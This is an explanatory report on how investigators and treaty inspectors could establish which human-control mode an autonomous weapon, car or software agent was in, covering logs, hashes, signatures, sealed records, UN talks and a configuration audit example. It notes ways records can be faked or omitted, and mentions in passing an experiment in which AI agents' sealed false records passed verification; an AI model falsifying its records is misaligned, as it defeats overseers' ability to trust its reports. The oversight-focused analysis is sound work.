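# Verifying which human-control mode an autonomous system was operating in

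## Control modes and the evidence for them

A control mode is the division of decisions between a human and a machine at a given moment. Many machines have several modes. A drone may fly under a pilot's direct command, pick its own targets while the pilot watches, or pick them with nobody watching. Cars, aircraft and computer programs have similar options. When such a machine kills someone, or one state accuses another of letting a machine do the killing, outsiders need to establish which mode was in force. This is difficult because the modes often differ by a single software setting, and the people best placed to know may have reasons not to say.

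### The modes in weapons, cars and software

The usual vocabulary for weapons places the human in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive governing such weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon is "semi-autonomous" and engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further human action after activation.

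The category depends on who chooses the target, not on how much of the process is automated. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, so long as an operator makes the choice. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if the instruction is to attack any tank of a given model, because the weapon then selects the targets. The directive also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, since they can attack without further input, so a weapon can be both autonomous and under human supervision.

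People routinely confuse these classes, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out, and the official wording may soon change. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the president ordered an update of the directive in June 2026; Just Security still described it as pending in July. Practice may also be moving from in the loop to on the loop. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors.

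The common scale for cars is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Level 2 is the most developed form of driver assistance. At this level, the system continuously helps with both steering and speed while the driver stays fully responsible for driving, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. From Level 3 upwards, the system itself drives while it is on.

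Remote driving does not fit on this scale. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it as the driving task done in real time by a person beyond line of sight of the vehicle, and adds that it "is not driving automation". A remote person can also assist a vehicle without driving it. In an example from SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a vehicle with an automated driving system needs to make a passing manoeuvre. A person in a control room can steer it through the manoeuvre, which is remote driving, or send instructions for the vehicle to carry out itself, which is remote assistance. A bystander would see the same manoeuvre in both cases.

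A software agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by issuing commands on a computer to edit files, send messages or start other programs. Its user can often choose between approving each command before it runs and approving none. Organisations can also set rules about approval. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires human review and approval of any AI-generated change to safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such a rule is not evidence that anyone reviewed a given change.

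### Authorised, selected and effective mode

Asking which mode a system was in combines several questions. The authorised mode is the one that an approval, permit or order allowed. The selected mode is the one somebody set. The effective mode is the one that governed the action, even if a different mode was authorised or selected.

Aviation has long experience with the gap between the mode a crew selects and the mode the system is in. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), US guidance on autopilots and automatic thrust, defines "select" as the crew's act of requesting a function and "engage" as the steady state that exists once the system has met the request. "Arm" is the stage in between, when the crew has requested a mode but the conditions for it do not yet hold. A "mode reversion" is an automatic change back to an earlier or default mode that the crew did not request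 and may not expect. The selector switch is evidence only of the selected mode, so the US rule on airliners, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, requires an indication of the current mode and does not accept the switch position as that indication.

An override is a human input that takes precedence over the automation on some or all controls, whether or not it switches the automation off. Under FAA guidance, an autopilot should disengage when a pilot pushes hard enough on the controls (25 pounds of force is enough on some aircraft types), but not when somebody bumps the column while getting into a seat. Automatic thrust, however, may stay engaged while the pilot moves the levers against it, so an entry reading "engaged" doesn't rule out that a human set the thrust. The same problem arises with cars. In a fatal crash at Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver had engaged the assistance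 system and overrode it with the accelerator pedal, according to preliminary NTSB findings.

Establishing the effective mode does not show whether the human exercised any judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any. The delegation had a position to defend, since the United States prefers the phrase "human judgment" to "human control", but its observation still holds. Conversely, the Congressional Research Service notes that the required human judgement does not mean manual control of the weapon; a commander may exercise it beforehand, when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

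A person's judgement is also harder to reconstruct from records than the mode a system was in. The US road safety regulator NHTSA, investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a system that relies on the driver's supervision, reviewed recorded driver responses in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. For 109 incidents the agency also estimated how long the hazard had been visible, and in just over half it was five seconds or more. These figures strongly suggest that many drivers were not supervising the system. However, this conclusion infers attention from the use of pedals and steering wheels, and the inference is weaker for any single driver than for the group.

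An invented case shows how much the four answers can differ. An air base has a gun for shooting down drones. The gun is approved only for direct command, so an operator must choose every target. On the night of an expected raid, the shift leader switches it to supervised operation, which lets the gun choose targets and the operator stop it. Then the data link between the gun and the console fails, and the software switches, as designed, to a default mode in which the gun engages targets without waiting for anyone. The operator does not know this. She studies an approaching object on a separate camera, concludes that it is one of the base's own drones and presses the stop button, but the gun fires four seconds later.

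The authorised mode was direct command, the selected mode was supervised operation and the effective mode was unsupervised operation. The operator exercised judgement carefully and correctly, but it had no effect on the gun. Even if every document from that night were accurate, an investigator who had only the console's record would get the effective mode wrong, because that record would show an attentive operator, a supervised setting and a stop command.

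### Why the mode is hard to see from outside

Arms inspectors are used to looking for physical objects, such as the rows of centrifuges a state needs to enrich uranium for a bomb, which are large and hard to explain away. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, contrasts this with autonomous weapons, where inspectors would mostly have to verify code, and lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on an otherwise remote-controlled weapon. Depending on its code, a drone with machine vision and an AI chip could have a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or neither.

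The inspector is trying to determine what the U.S. Department of Defense directive calls the "operating state," which it defines as a variable, or a list of variables, reflecting the status of the system. If the mode is held in a computer's working memory and not saved to permanent storage, it can be lost when the power goes off.

A weapon's behaviour offers some clues to its control mode. Kallenborn suggests that outside sensors might detect a weapon reacting faster than a person could, and that people are unlikely to be steering several hundred drones individually. He also notes that drones following a preprogrammed route would look much the same, and that arms controllers are not particularly worried about those. Drones that change their behaviour as events unfold would be better evidence. But these clues mainly help establish whether a human was steering or choosing. Outside sensors could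 not detect a supervisor who watches and lets the attack proceed.

The mode can also change within a second. In 2022, NHTSA reported on sixteen crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or roadwork scenes, and found that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. It could be true of such a crash that Autopilot was off at the moment of impact, but a court could learn almost nothing from that about whether the driver or Autopilot drove the car into danger. A recorder that logged the mode once a second might miss the change or record it at the wrong time, so the useful evidence is a history of the mode over the seconds or minutes before the event.

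### Firmware, logs, hashes and signatures

Most of the evidence depends on a few basic tools, none of them specific to weapons or cars.

Firmware, the software stored in a device's memory that runs its hardware, determines what a setting does. One version of the gun's firmware might give the operator ten seconds to object under "supervised operation", and the next might give two seconds under the same selector label. To interpret the setting, an investigator needs to know which version the gun was running.

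Configuration control means recording which software version and settings each unit carries and who approved every change. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's software guidance similarly requires teams to record which AI models and versions they use to generate or test software.

A log is a time-ordered record that a system makes of its own events. It contains only what the system's programmers chose to record. If they recorded the position of the selector but not automatic reversions, the log shows the selected mode but not the effective one. Each entry normally carries a time stamp, which is the date and time according to the device's clock, and the clocks of different devices disagree. Suppose the console on the air base ran nine seconds fast and the operator pressed the stop button four seconds before the shot. Anyone who compared the two logs without correcting for the error would place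 the button press five seconds after the shot.

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. To check a log, an examiner computes its hash and compares it with the one recorded on the night in question. If the two match, the log is the same file. This check is useful only if whoever might have altered the log could not also have replaced the earlier hash with a new one. Because a hash does not reveal the file's contents, it is suitable for secret material, and one treaty proposal would have states seal their records of human control in this way.

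A digital signature adds evidence of who produced a file. The signing device uses a secret number, its private key, to compute a code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the code for exactly this file. An outsider then knows that the entry was signed with the gun's key and that nobody has changed it since. But anyone who steals the key can sign whatever they like, and if the device writes a false entry, its signature will still be valid.

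### Who needs the answer, and how sure they must be

Commanders are the first to need evidence of which control mode a weapon was in. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires the heads of combatant commands to use these weapons consistently with their approval, and to ensure that nobody uses or modifies them outside the policy without a specific new approval. A commander who suspects that a gun has entered the wrong mode can take it out of service within the hour on weak evidence, and lose little if the suspicion is wrong.

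Accident investigators have more time and a different aim. The NTSB seeks the probable cause of a crash so it can recommend ways to prevent similar ones. A probable cause is enough for that purpose. If the driver could easily have misread the mode, the design may deserve a recommendation even if investigators never establish what the driver believed.

A regulator such as NHTSA looks for defects across a whole fleet, so it can tolerate some mistaken records as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

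Courts judge one person or company over one event. In common-law countries, a civil claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Despite the uncorrected clocks from the air base, a civil court might find from other evidence that the operator pressed the button in time. If the shift leader were prosecuted, the defence could rely entirely on the same nine seconds.

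Treaty inspectors are still hypothetical, because no treaty yet gives them this job. At the UN talks in Geneva in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), ahead of a review conference in November. Inspectors under such a treaty would have no settled standard of proof, and the accused state would hold most of the evidence. Kallenborn concedes that forensic work on drones is unlikely to be a cure-all and recommends combining it with other information, such as intercepted orders. The combined evidence may be enough for diplomatic or economic sanctions, which governments can impose without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof.

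The evidence ranges from official documents to recovered weapons. A state could seal records of human control as it makes them and open them only when challenged. Approval papers, configuration records and logged authorisations help show which mode an authority allowed and which software a unit was supposed to carry. Examiners can compare these records with the installed software, though some mode changes leave no trace in it. For automated vehicles, regulators have begun to require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), a dedicated recorder that shows whether the human or the system was driving. Crash investigators have had to work with less specialised data, and their published cases show where it fails. After military incidents, the only evidence may be a recovered weapon and two governments' accounts of it. Software agents are the easiest to experiment on, since a researcher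 can run the same agent many times and compare its log with what it did.

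## Sealed records of human control: the treaty proposal and its logic

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) sets out a detailed plan for proving to outsiders which control mode a weapon was in. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a treaty against autonomous weapons. Their treaty would require a human to choose the target and decide to attack every time a state used a robotic weapon, with a narrow exception for defence against incoming missiles and shells. States could keep their remotely controlled weapons, so a state accused of a breach would need a way to show that a person had given the command. Under the plan, the state would seal a record of each attack when it happened and open the record later if inspectors asked.

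### Why inspecting the weapon beforehand is not enough

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, gun mounts and the absence of a cockpit. But Altmann (2024) estimates in *Verification Is Possible* that around 40 countries already own armed drones, and he doesn't expect them to give these up soon. If a treaty allows remotely controlled weapons but bans autonomous ones, the same machine can be legal or banned depending on how it is controlled.

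Semi-autonomous weapons, as the US defines them, may already automate almost everything except the choice of target, and Gubrud and Altmann write that conversion to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". An inspector would have to establish that no such switch exists anywhere in the software, which they call "virtually impossible". They don't explain why, but to rule out an autonomous mode, the inspector would have to understand everything the program can do, including what it does with data loaded later.

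They also expect armed forces to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive, and recent diplomacy supports that expectation. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at UN talks in September 2026 that nothing in the text under discussion should require states to share source code.

Altmann added in 2024 that even if a state let inspectors read the control program and they found nothing wrong, the state could quickly upload a modified version that attacks autonomously. A clean inspection therefore gives assurance only for the day of the visit, unless there is a way to prove later which software the weapon has loaded. Attestation is meant to provide that proof.

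This argument applies to individual weapons more than to whole weapons programmes. Gubrud and Altmann think that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. This offers some reassurance about entirely new weapons, but less about the case that worried them most, in which a proven remote-controlled weapon receives new software.

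The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on the technology, concluded that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". Altmann quotes this conclusion and disagrees with it, although he accepts that nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon is unable to attack autonomously. He proposes checking after each attack instead. If a treaty requires a human to control every attack, a state can show that it complied each time, and inspectors can examine evidence of what happened rather than having to prove that a capability is absent. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the commission wrote "currently" and recommended work on technical means of verification.

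### How the scheme works

The main record comes from the operator's console. It contains the video and other data that the operator saw, a separate video of the console with the operator's hands on the controls, the commands that the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the commander accountable for the attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggest putting these codes in physical keys. The two people would have to guard the keys, and the weapon would not work without them. In Altmann's later version, the recording runs from just before target selection until shortly after the command to engage. The state keeps all this material.

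A "glass box" at the console then seals the record. The name is a play on "black box", because anyone can study the device's hardware and software. The glass box stores a hash of the record alongside the time of the engagement command. Together they form a "use-of-force identifier" unique to that attack.

The weapon carries a second glass box. This box detects when a missile is launched or a gun is fired, either independently or through a signal from the weapon. It stores the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's data, while the weapon keeps the data themselves until the state downloads them. Immediately after the engagement, the console's box sends its identifier over the weapon's ordinary communications link, and the weapon's box stores it. If inspectors later find the identifier there, they know that the weapon was in contact with that console at about the time of the attack.

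The inspectors would work for the treaty's implementing organisation, and states would have to register all their remotely operated weapons with it. Inspectors would visit periodically to check that the state had installed the glass boxes properly and that they worked, and to download the identifiers. For more frequent collection, Altmann suggests that control stations copy their identifiers to a national server, from which the organisation could fetch them over a secure channel.

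In the 2013 paper, the organisation asks for a record only when it has enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. Altmann adds the option of choosing attacks at random. He expects disclosure to be delayed by months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the footage no longer helps an enemy. A challenge might follow outward signs such as an implausibly fast reaction or a swarm with too many independent groups for human operators. The state then hands over the record, and the organisation checks it against the hash it has held since the last collection.

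Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need a different arrangement because their glass boxes are destroyed too. In Altmann's variant, such a weapon sends its data to the control station before the attack, and the station computes and stores both hashes. This evidence is much weaker because the two halves of the record no longer come from boxes in different places, and no record covers the time after the last transmission. If jamming cuts the link during the final approach, the record ends just when an on-board computer might take over. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still have to be worked out.

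The drone-defence gun in the earlier example, whose console record was misleading, shows why the second box is useful. A glass box on the gun would have recorded a shot with no identifier, because nobody had issued an engagement command. An investigator would then have known that the gun was not under direct command. However, the mismatch would not have shown whether the gun was operating supervised or unsupervised, since an operator doesn't command each shot in either mode. Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme to prove that a human was in the loop. They would also like it to cover the defensive weapons that their treaty permits under supervision, but in 2024 Altmann still listed automatic close-in defence as an open question.

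### Comparing the times of the command and the shot

Suppose the console's box seals an engagement command at 10:15:02.4, and the weapon's box records a shot at 10:15:03.1. The command came 0.7 seconds before the shot, which is consistent with an attack under human command. If the weapon's box instead records the shot at 10:15:02.1, 0.3 seconds before the command, that command cannot have caused the shot. Somebody may have given an earlier command from another console, or the weapon may have fired by itself.

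This all assumes the clocks were right. If each clock can be wrong by up to *e* seconds in either direction, the gap between the two entries can be wrong by up to 2*e*, so the order of events is certain only when the recorded gap is larger than 2*e*. Each clock therefore has to be accurate to within 0.35 seconds for the gap of 0.7 seconds, and to within 0.15 seconds for the gap of 0.3 seconds. Satellite navigation signals can keep clocks far more accurate than that, but armies routinely jam those signals in war. With an error like the nine seconds on the air base, neither gap would establish which event came first.

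The scheme sends the identifier to the weapon after the engagement. It would depend less on clocks if the weapon's box had to receive the identifier before releasing the trigger. A stored identifier followed by a shot would then show that the command came first, since nobody can send a hash before the console has computed it. The 2013 paper mentions "handshaking" between the operator and the system, but as a way to confirm the operator's choice. With the changed order, a weapon could not fire if the link failed between the command and the shot, and a military might well refuse to accept that.

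Showing that the command came before the shot doesn't prove that it caused the shot. The weapon might have been in an autonomous mode and have fired at 10:15:03.1 whatever the operator did. To rule this out, inspectors need other evidence, such as the weapon's own data. They also need the console footage to check whether the operator had time to choose the target. If the target first appeared on her screen at 10:15:02.2 and she gave the command 0.2 seconds later, she had about as long as a person needs to react to a flash of light, which is too little time to choose a target.

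### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash rules out changes made after the record was sealed, so an accused state cannot later substitute staged footage of an operator acting conscientiously. It would have had to produce the fake at the time of the attack, before it knew what other evidence would emerge, and the fake would have to agree with the weapon's data, the wreckage and witness accounts.

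The hash reliably protects outsiders only once they hold a copy. Until then, the state holds the record, the console and the glass box. If inspectors come twice a year, the evidence depends for up to six months on the box resisting tampering by the state. Remote collection shortens this period, although the intermediate server also belongs to the state.

A record can also be false from the start, because the glass box hashes whatever data the console supplies. If a console generated its own engagement commands and added old footage of somebody's hands, the record would still have a valid hash. In an experiment on AI agents, described later, seals on false records also passed verification. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They claim only that a state would find the trail of evidence hard to forge. The physical keys have a similar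 limit. They prove that a key was in the console but provide little evidence of who put it there, and an officer might leave hers in place for a whole shift.

Leaving an attack out of the system is probably easier than faking a record of it. A state could use an unregistered weapon without a glass box, or disconnect the sensor that detects a shot. Inspecting randomly chosen records can't detect these omissions. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has sealed records of 1,000 attacks, 50 of which lacked a genuine human command. Inspectors who open 60 records at random have about a 96 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 50, though they still have to recognise it. If the state never sealed records of those 50 attacks, the chance is zero however many records the inspectors open.

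Inspectors can find unrecorded attacks only with evidence from outside the system. Altmann proposes interviewing witnesses and searching the internet, and Kallenborn's forensic approach starts from recovered weapons. Inspectors could also count a unit's missiles and compare the number missing with the number of recorded launches.

Innocent states will lose records too. If artillery destroys a control station, the footage stored there is gone, and a hash in the inspectors' database proves only that the footage once existed. Neither paper settles what should happen when a state cannot produce a record. A treaty would need a rule for this, because a guilty state would otherwise have a strong incentive to destroy the record.

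Even a true and complete record doesn't show that the operator exercised judgement. Gubrud and Altmann try to secure that judgement through requirements for the people and their equipment. The operator may have to take an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to select a target in ambiguous cases, and again to start the engagement. The commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude much of the automatic target ranking that US policy allows in semi-autonomous weapons. The footage could show whether the information was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it, but not what she concluded from it.

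Anyone who broke into the organisation's database would learn how often each unit had attacked and when, because each identifier includes a time stamp and the inspectors know which box it came from. Gubrud and Altmann write that an intruder would find "only strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. A cautious state would want to seal the times as well and disclose them only with the record.

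### Hash chains and hash trees

Separate hashes offer little protection against deletion. If a state erases both a record and its hash before the inspectors arrive, the remaining hashes look normal. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in ordinary security logs, where an intruder may want to erase the traces of a break-in.

In a hash chain, each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

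*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)*

Here *rₙ* is the *n*th record, *H* is the hash function and *hₙ* is the resulting hash. If somebody removes the record of attack 17, the stored hash for attack 18 no longer matches the recalculated one. Swapping two records also causes a mismatch. An inspector who has copied only the latest hash can therefore detect any later change to the records before it.

The owner of the log can still rewrite any entries made since the last hash that an outsider holds. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1998) makes this harder with a secret key that keeps changing. The machine uses the current key to authenticate an entry, derives the next key from it by a calculation that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the first key, so it can recompute the others and check every entry. An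 intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the noon key and cannot forge the morning's entries, but can write anything from noon onwards.

This method assumes that the machine was trustworthy until somebody broke into it. Treaty inspectors have a harder problem because they suspect the state that owns the machine and has had it from the beginning. The changing key would protect the record of an attack only if the glass box kept the key out of the state's reach.

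Chains are also poor at revealing that entries are missing from the end. If the last three of 40 entries disappear, the remaining 37 still form a valid chain. One remedy is for the glass box to add an entry every hour, even when nobody has fired, so that missing entries leave a visible gap. Another is to send the latest hash to an outsider more often.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest, which fits the treaty case better. In their scheme, the log-keeper builds a tree of hashes, computing a hash of each record, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole log. To prove that a record is in the log, the log-keeper supplies the record and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root. For 1,000 attacks, about ten hashes are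 enough.

The log-keeper can also prove that a later root extends an earlier one. If the treaty organisation held roots from March and September, it could check that the September log contained every entry in the March log, unchanged and in the same order, without the state having to disclose the contents of any entry.

A hash tree would also let states reveal selected details of an attack, as Gubrud and Altmann want. A single hash can confirm only the complete record, so if the state blacks out one corner of the video, the hash no longer matches. The glass box could instead compute separate hashes for the sensor video, the view of the operator's hands, the commands and the identity codes, and combine them in a small tree. The state could then disclose the commands and keep the sensor video secret. Short items such as identity codes would need random data added before hashing, since otherwise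 an outsider could try every possible code until one produced the right hash.

Crosby and Wallach's method works only if the parties checking the log compare the roots they have received, because a dishonest log-keeper could otherwise show them different logs. A single treaty organisation can compare roots easily. It would take more effort if states inspected one another, but Altmann considers that arrangement less suitable for an international treaty.

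Neither chains nor trees help with an attack that was never logged. They also preserve the order in which entries arrived, which may differ from the order in which events occurred.

### Records and traceability in the UN talks

The scheme was still a concept in 2024. Altmann wanted engineers to develop the glass boxes and the data transmission and test them in simulations, and he called for a systematic study of how states might cheat. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, but he gives no figures. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

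A duty to keep such records could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts or bans weapons that states consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. It has 128 member states, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its Group of Governmental Experts spent the three years to September 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

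The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had no provision on traceability or record-keeping. It did require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. An accused state would therefore control both the evidence and the investigation.

By July 2026, the draft included a requirement for traceability, which usually means that people can reconstruct afterwards how a system came to act as it did. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the paragraph, which also required predictability, reliability and explainability, as essential. A traceability requirement would have fallen well short of requiring sealed records and outside inspectors, but states could hardly have met it without keeping some record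 of what their weapons did.

The requirement disappeared within days of the final session's start. On 3 September, the chair told delegates that some of them did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed or as having a shared interpretation. He kept the paragraph, with added clarifications, because it mattered to many others, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. In another United Nations transcript from the session, a delegation named traceability among the provisions it supported.

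Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group agreed its final text in the early hours of 5 September, and that the text does not mention traceability, predictability, reliability or explainability. The organisation, which wants a binding treaty, says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. This is consistent with their general positions. Reuters reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment. The following week, Russia argued that each state should decide the forms and methods of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting.

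The text's definition of an autonomous weapon creates a different problem for sealed records. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what it was designed for. A remotely controlled drone with an unused autonomous mode might therefore meet the definition even if a human commanded all its attacks. Sealed records could support the claim that nobody used the mode in those attacks, which may be enough for a rule about use. For a rule about possession, inspectors would again have to prove that the software had no such mode.

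The text also regulates autonomous weapons, whereas Gubrud and Altmann wanted to ban most of them. If a state may lawfully let a weapon choose its own targets within limits, there may be no engagement command to seal. Sealed records could still be useful if they contained the limits. The December draft called on states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. If a state deposited a hash of these settings before launch, it could not pass off wider limits as the original ones after something went wrong.

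The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. The new group could put traceability back into the text, but it would face the same objections as in September.

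Altmann also suggests a version that states could begin without a treaty. They would deposit their hashes with a trusted intermediary, which could confirm on request that a recording was authentic. A state accused over an attack could then publish its footage and ask the intermediary to check it. If the state had not deposited a hash for that attack, the intermediary would have nothing to compare the footage with.

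## Certified modes, configuration control and logged authorisation

A console would seal its record at the moment of an attack. An authority approves the machine's modes and the conditions for using them earlier, often years earlier.

### What an approval contains

A useful approval lists the modes, the conditions for entering and leaving each one, and the software version it applies to. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) includes a simple case, "dual mode" vehicles, which are driven either by a driver or by the automated system without supervision. These vehicles may change mode only at a standstill. Where the design provides for an on-board or remote operator, that person may activate or deactivate the system but may not drive.

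After a crash, the standstill rule can help establish which mode the vehicle was in. If the vehicle conformed to the rule and a camera shows it pulling away from its last stop with nobody in the driver's seat, it was in automated mode until it next stopped.

An airliner's autopilot has many more modes and changes between them in flight. During an automatic approach, for example, the pilot presses a button to arm the approach mode while the aircraft is still some way from the runway. The mode engages when the aircraft meets the radio beam that leads to the runway and ends when the pilot disconnects the autopilot or breaks off the landing. The flight manual, which the regulator approves, also sets limits, such as the lowest height at which the crew may use the autopilot.

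To have an aircraft type certified, the manufacturer must show that these changes of mode are safe and that the crew can see them. The US airliner rule that does not accept the switch position as an indication of the mode also requires a quick way for each pilot to disconnect the autopilot, and limits how sharply the aircraft may react when a mode engages. When the autopilot disengages, both a light and a sound must warn the pilots. Investigators can check the flight data against the sound, because the cockpit voice recorder should normally have picked it up. If the data show a disconnection but the recording has no warning, either the data are wrong or the warning failed.

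Certification applies to a particular design, including its software. Maintenance records connect that design to an individual aircraft. Under US rules, each entry must describe the work, give its date, and include the signature and certificate number of the person who approved the aircraft's return to service. An investigator can start from the certified design and use the signed entries to work out which software the aircraft should have had when it crashed.

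### Software numbers and update records for vehicles

Cars can receive new software without a trip to a workshop, so UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates, and approval authorities assess that system. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States.

The regulation uses software identification numbers, written RXSWIN, where X stands for the regulation under which an authority approved the system. For example, R157SWIN identifies the software relevant to automated lane keeping. The European Commission uses the same type of identifier for fully automated vehicles.

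The manufacturer chooses the number and has to change it only when an update leads to a new approval or an extension of the old one, whereas a hash changes with every alteration to the software. An update that raised the top speed of an automated mode would probably need an extension, and so a new number, but one that fixed a fault in the heater that keeps a sensor free of ice might not. Two cars with the same number can therefore have different software.

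To find the difference, an investigator needs the register that the manufacturer must keep for each number. The register lists the relevant software versions before and after every update, with data for checking their integrity, such as hashes. The manufacturer must also record each update's purpose, its target vehicles, and the configuration of the approved systems before and after, including relevant parameters. The manufacturer must assess whether the update adds or enables any function that was absent or disabled at approval. This assessment is especially useful for establishing a control mode, because a manufacturer can sell a car with a dormant mode and switch it on a year later.

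Investigators can usually read the number through the car's diagnostic port, but this gives the number stored at the time of the reading, which may be weeks after the crash. The manufacturer's files contain the last configuration the company knew of, so they may not include an owner's illicit modification.

### A configuration audit, step by step

In a configuration audit, an examiner compares the machine that an authority approved with the machine as it is now, and accounts for every difference. An invented case shows how this works. A container port uses patrol vehicles with three modes. An operator drives the vehicle remotely under direct command. In supervised operation it drives itself while the operator watches its cameras and can stop it, and in unsupervised operation it drives itself with nobody watching. The approval permits these changes of mode:

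| From | To direct command | To supervised | To unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | – | Operator requests it while the vehicle is stationary | Not permitted |
| Supervised | Operator takes the controls | – | Duty manager authorises it and the vehicle is inside the fence |
| Unsupervised | Not permitted | Operator connects to the vehicle | – |

In supervised operation, the vehicle must also stop if it has received no signal from the operator's console for two seconds.

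At 02:40 one October night, vehicle 07 hits a dock worker outside the fence. The port's management says the vehicle was in supervised operation, and the vehicle's log records the same mode.

The auditor first obtains the approved baseline, preferably from the authority's files, since the port could have altered its own copy. The baseline specifies program version 4.2 and revision C of the settings file, with a hash for each. The auditor then checks the delivery papers, which show that vehicle 07 arrived with that program and those settings and give the serial number of its computer.

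The auditor then lists every later change and who approved it. In May, a technician replaced the radio and the site engineer signed the entry. In July, the manufacturer installed version 4.3. The authority had already extended its approval to this version without changing the settings. In September, a technician attended to "repeated stops behind warehouse 6". This entry has no approver and mentions no change to the software or settings. If the records are complete, vehicle 07 should have version 4.3 and revision C.

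Finally, the auditor examines the vehicle as found. The program's hash matches version 4.3, so a check of the software version alone would have passed the vehicle. The settings file is still labelled revision C, but its hash doesn't match the approved file's. A line-by-line comparison shows one difference: the vehicle is set to stop after 600 seconds without a signal, instead of the approved 2 seconds.

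The September entry suggests an innocent explanation. The vehicle kept losing its signal behind the warehouse, and the technician may have raised the limit to keep it moving. However, the audit cannot prove who changed the value, or that the change came before the collision. The file's date comes from the vehicle's own clock, and somebody could have edited the file afterwards.

The altered value does not establish the effective mode either. If the link worked all night, the vehicle remained under supervision and the longer limit made no difference. Suppose another company runs the port's wireless network, and its records show no traffic between the console and vehicle 07 after 02:31. The approved setting would have stopped the vehicle two seconds later, but the altered one allowed it to keep driving until 02:41. At the time of the collision nobody could see its camera feeds or stop it, so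 the effective mode was unsupervised operation, although everyone on site could honestly have believed otherwise.

Auditors can also check the vehicle's log against the table of permitted mode changes. If the log showed vehicle 07 going straight from direct command to unsupervised operation, which the table does not permit, either an entry would be missing or the software would not match the approval. But an audit compares only the items on its list, so it could miss a setting hidden elsewhere in the software.

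### Recording who enabled a mode

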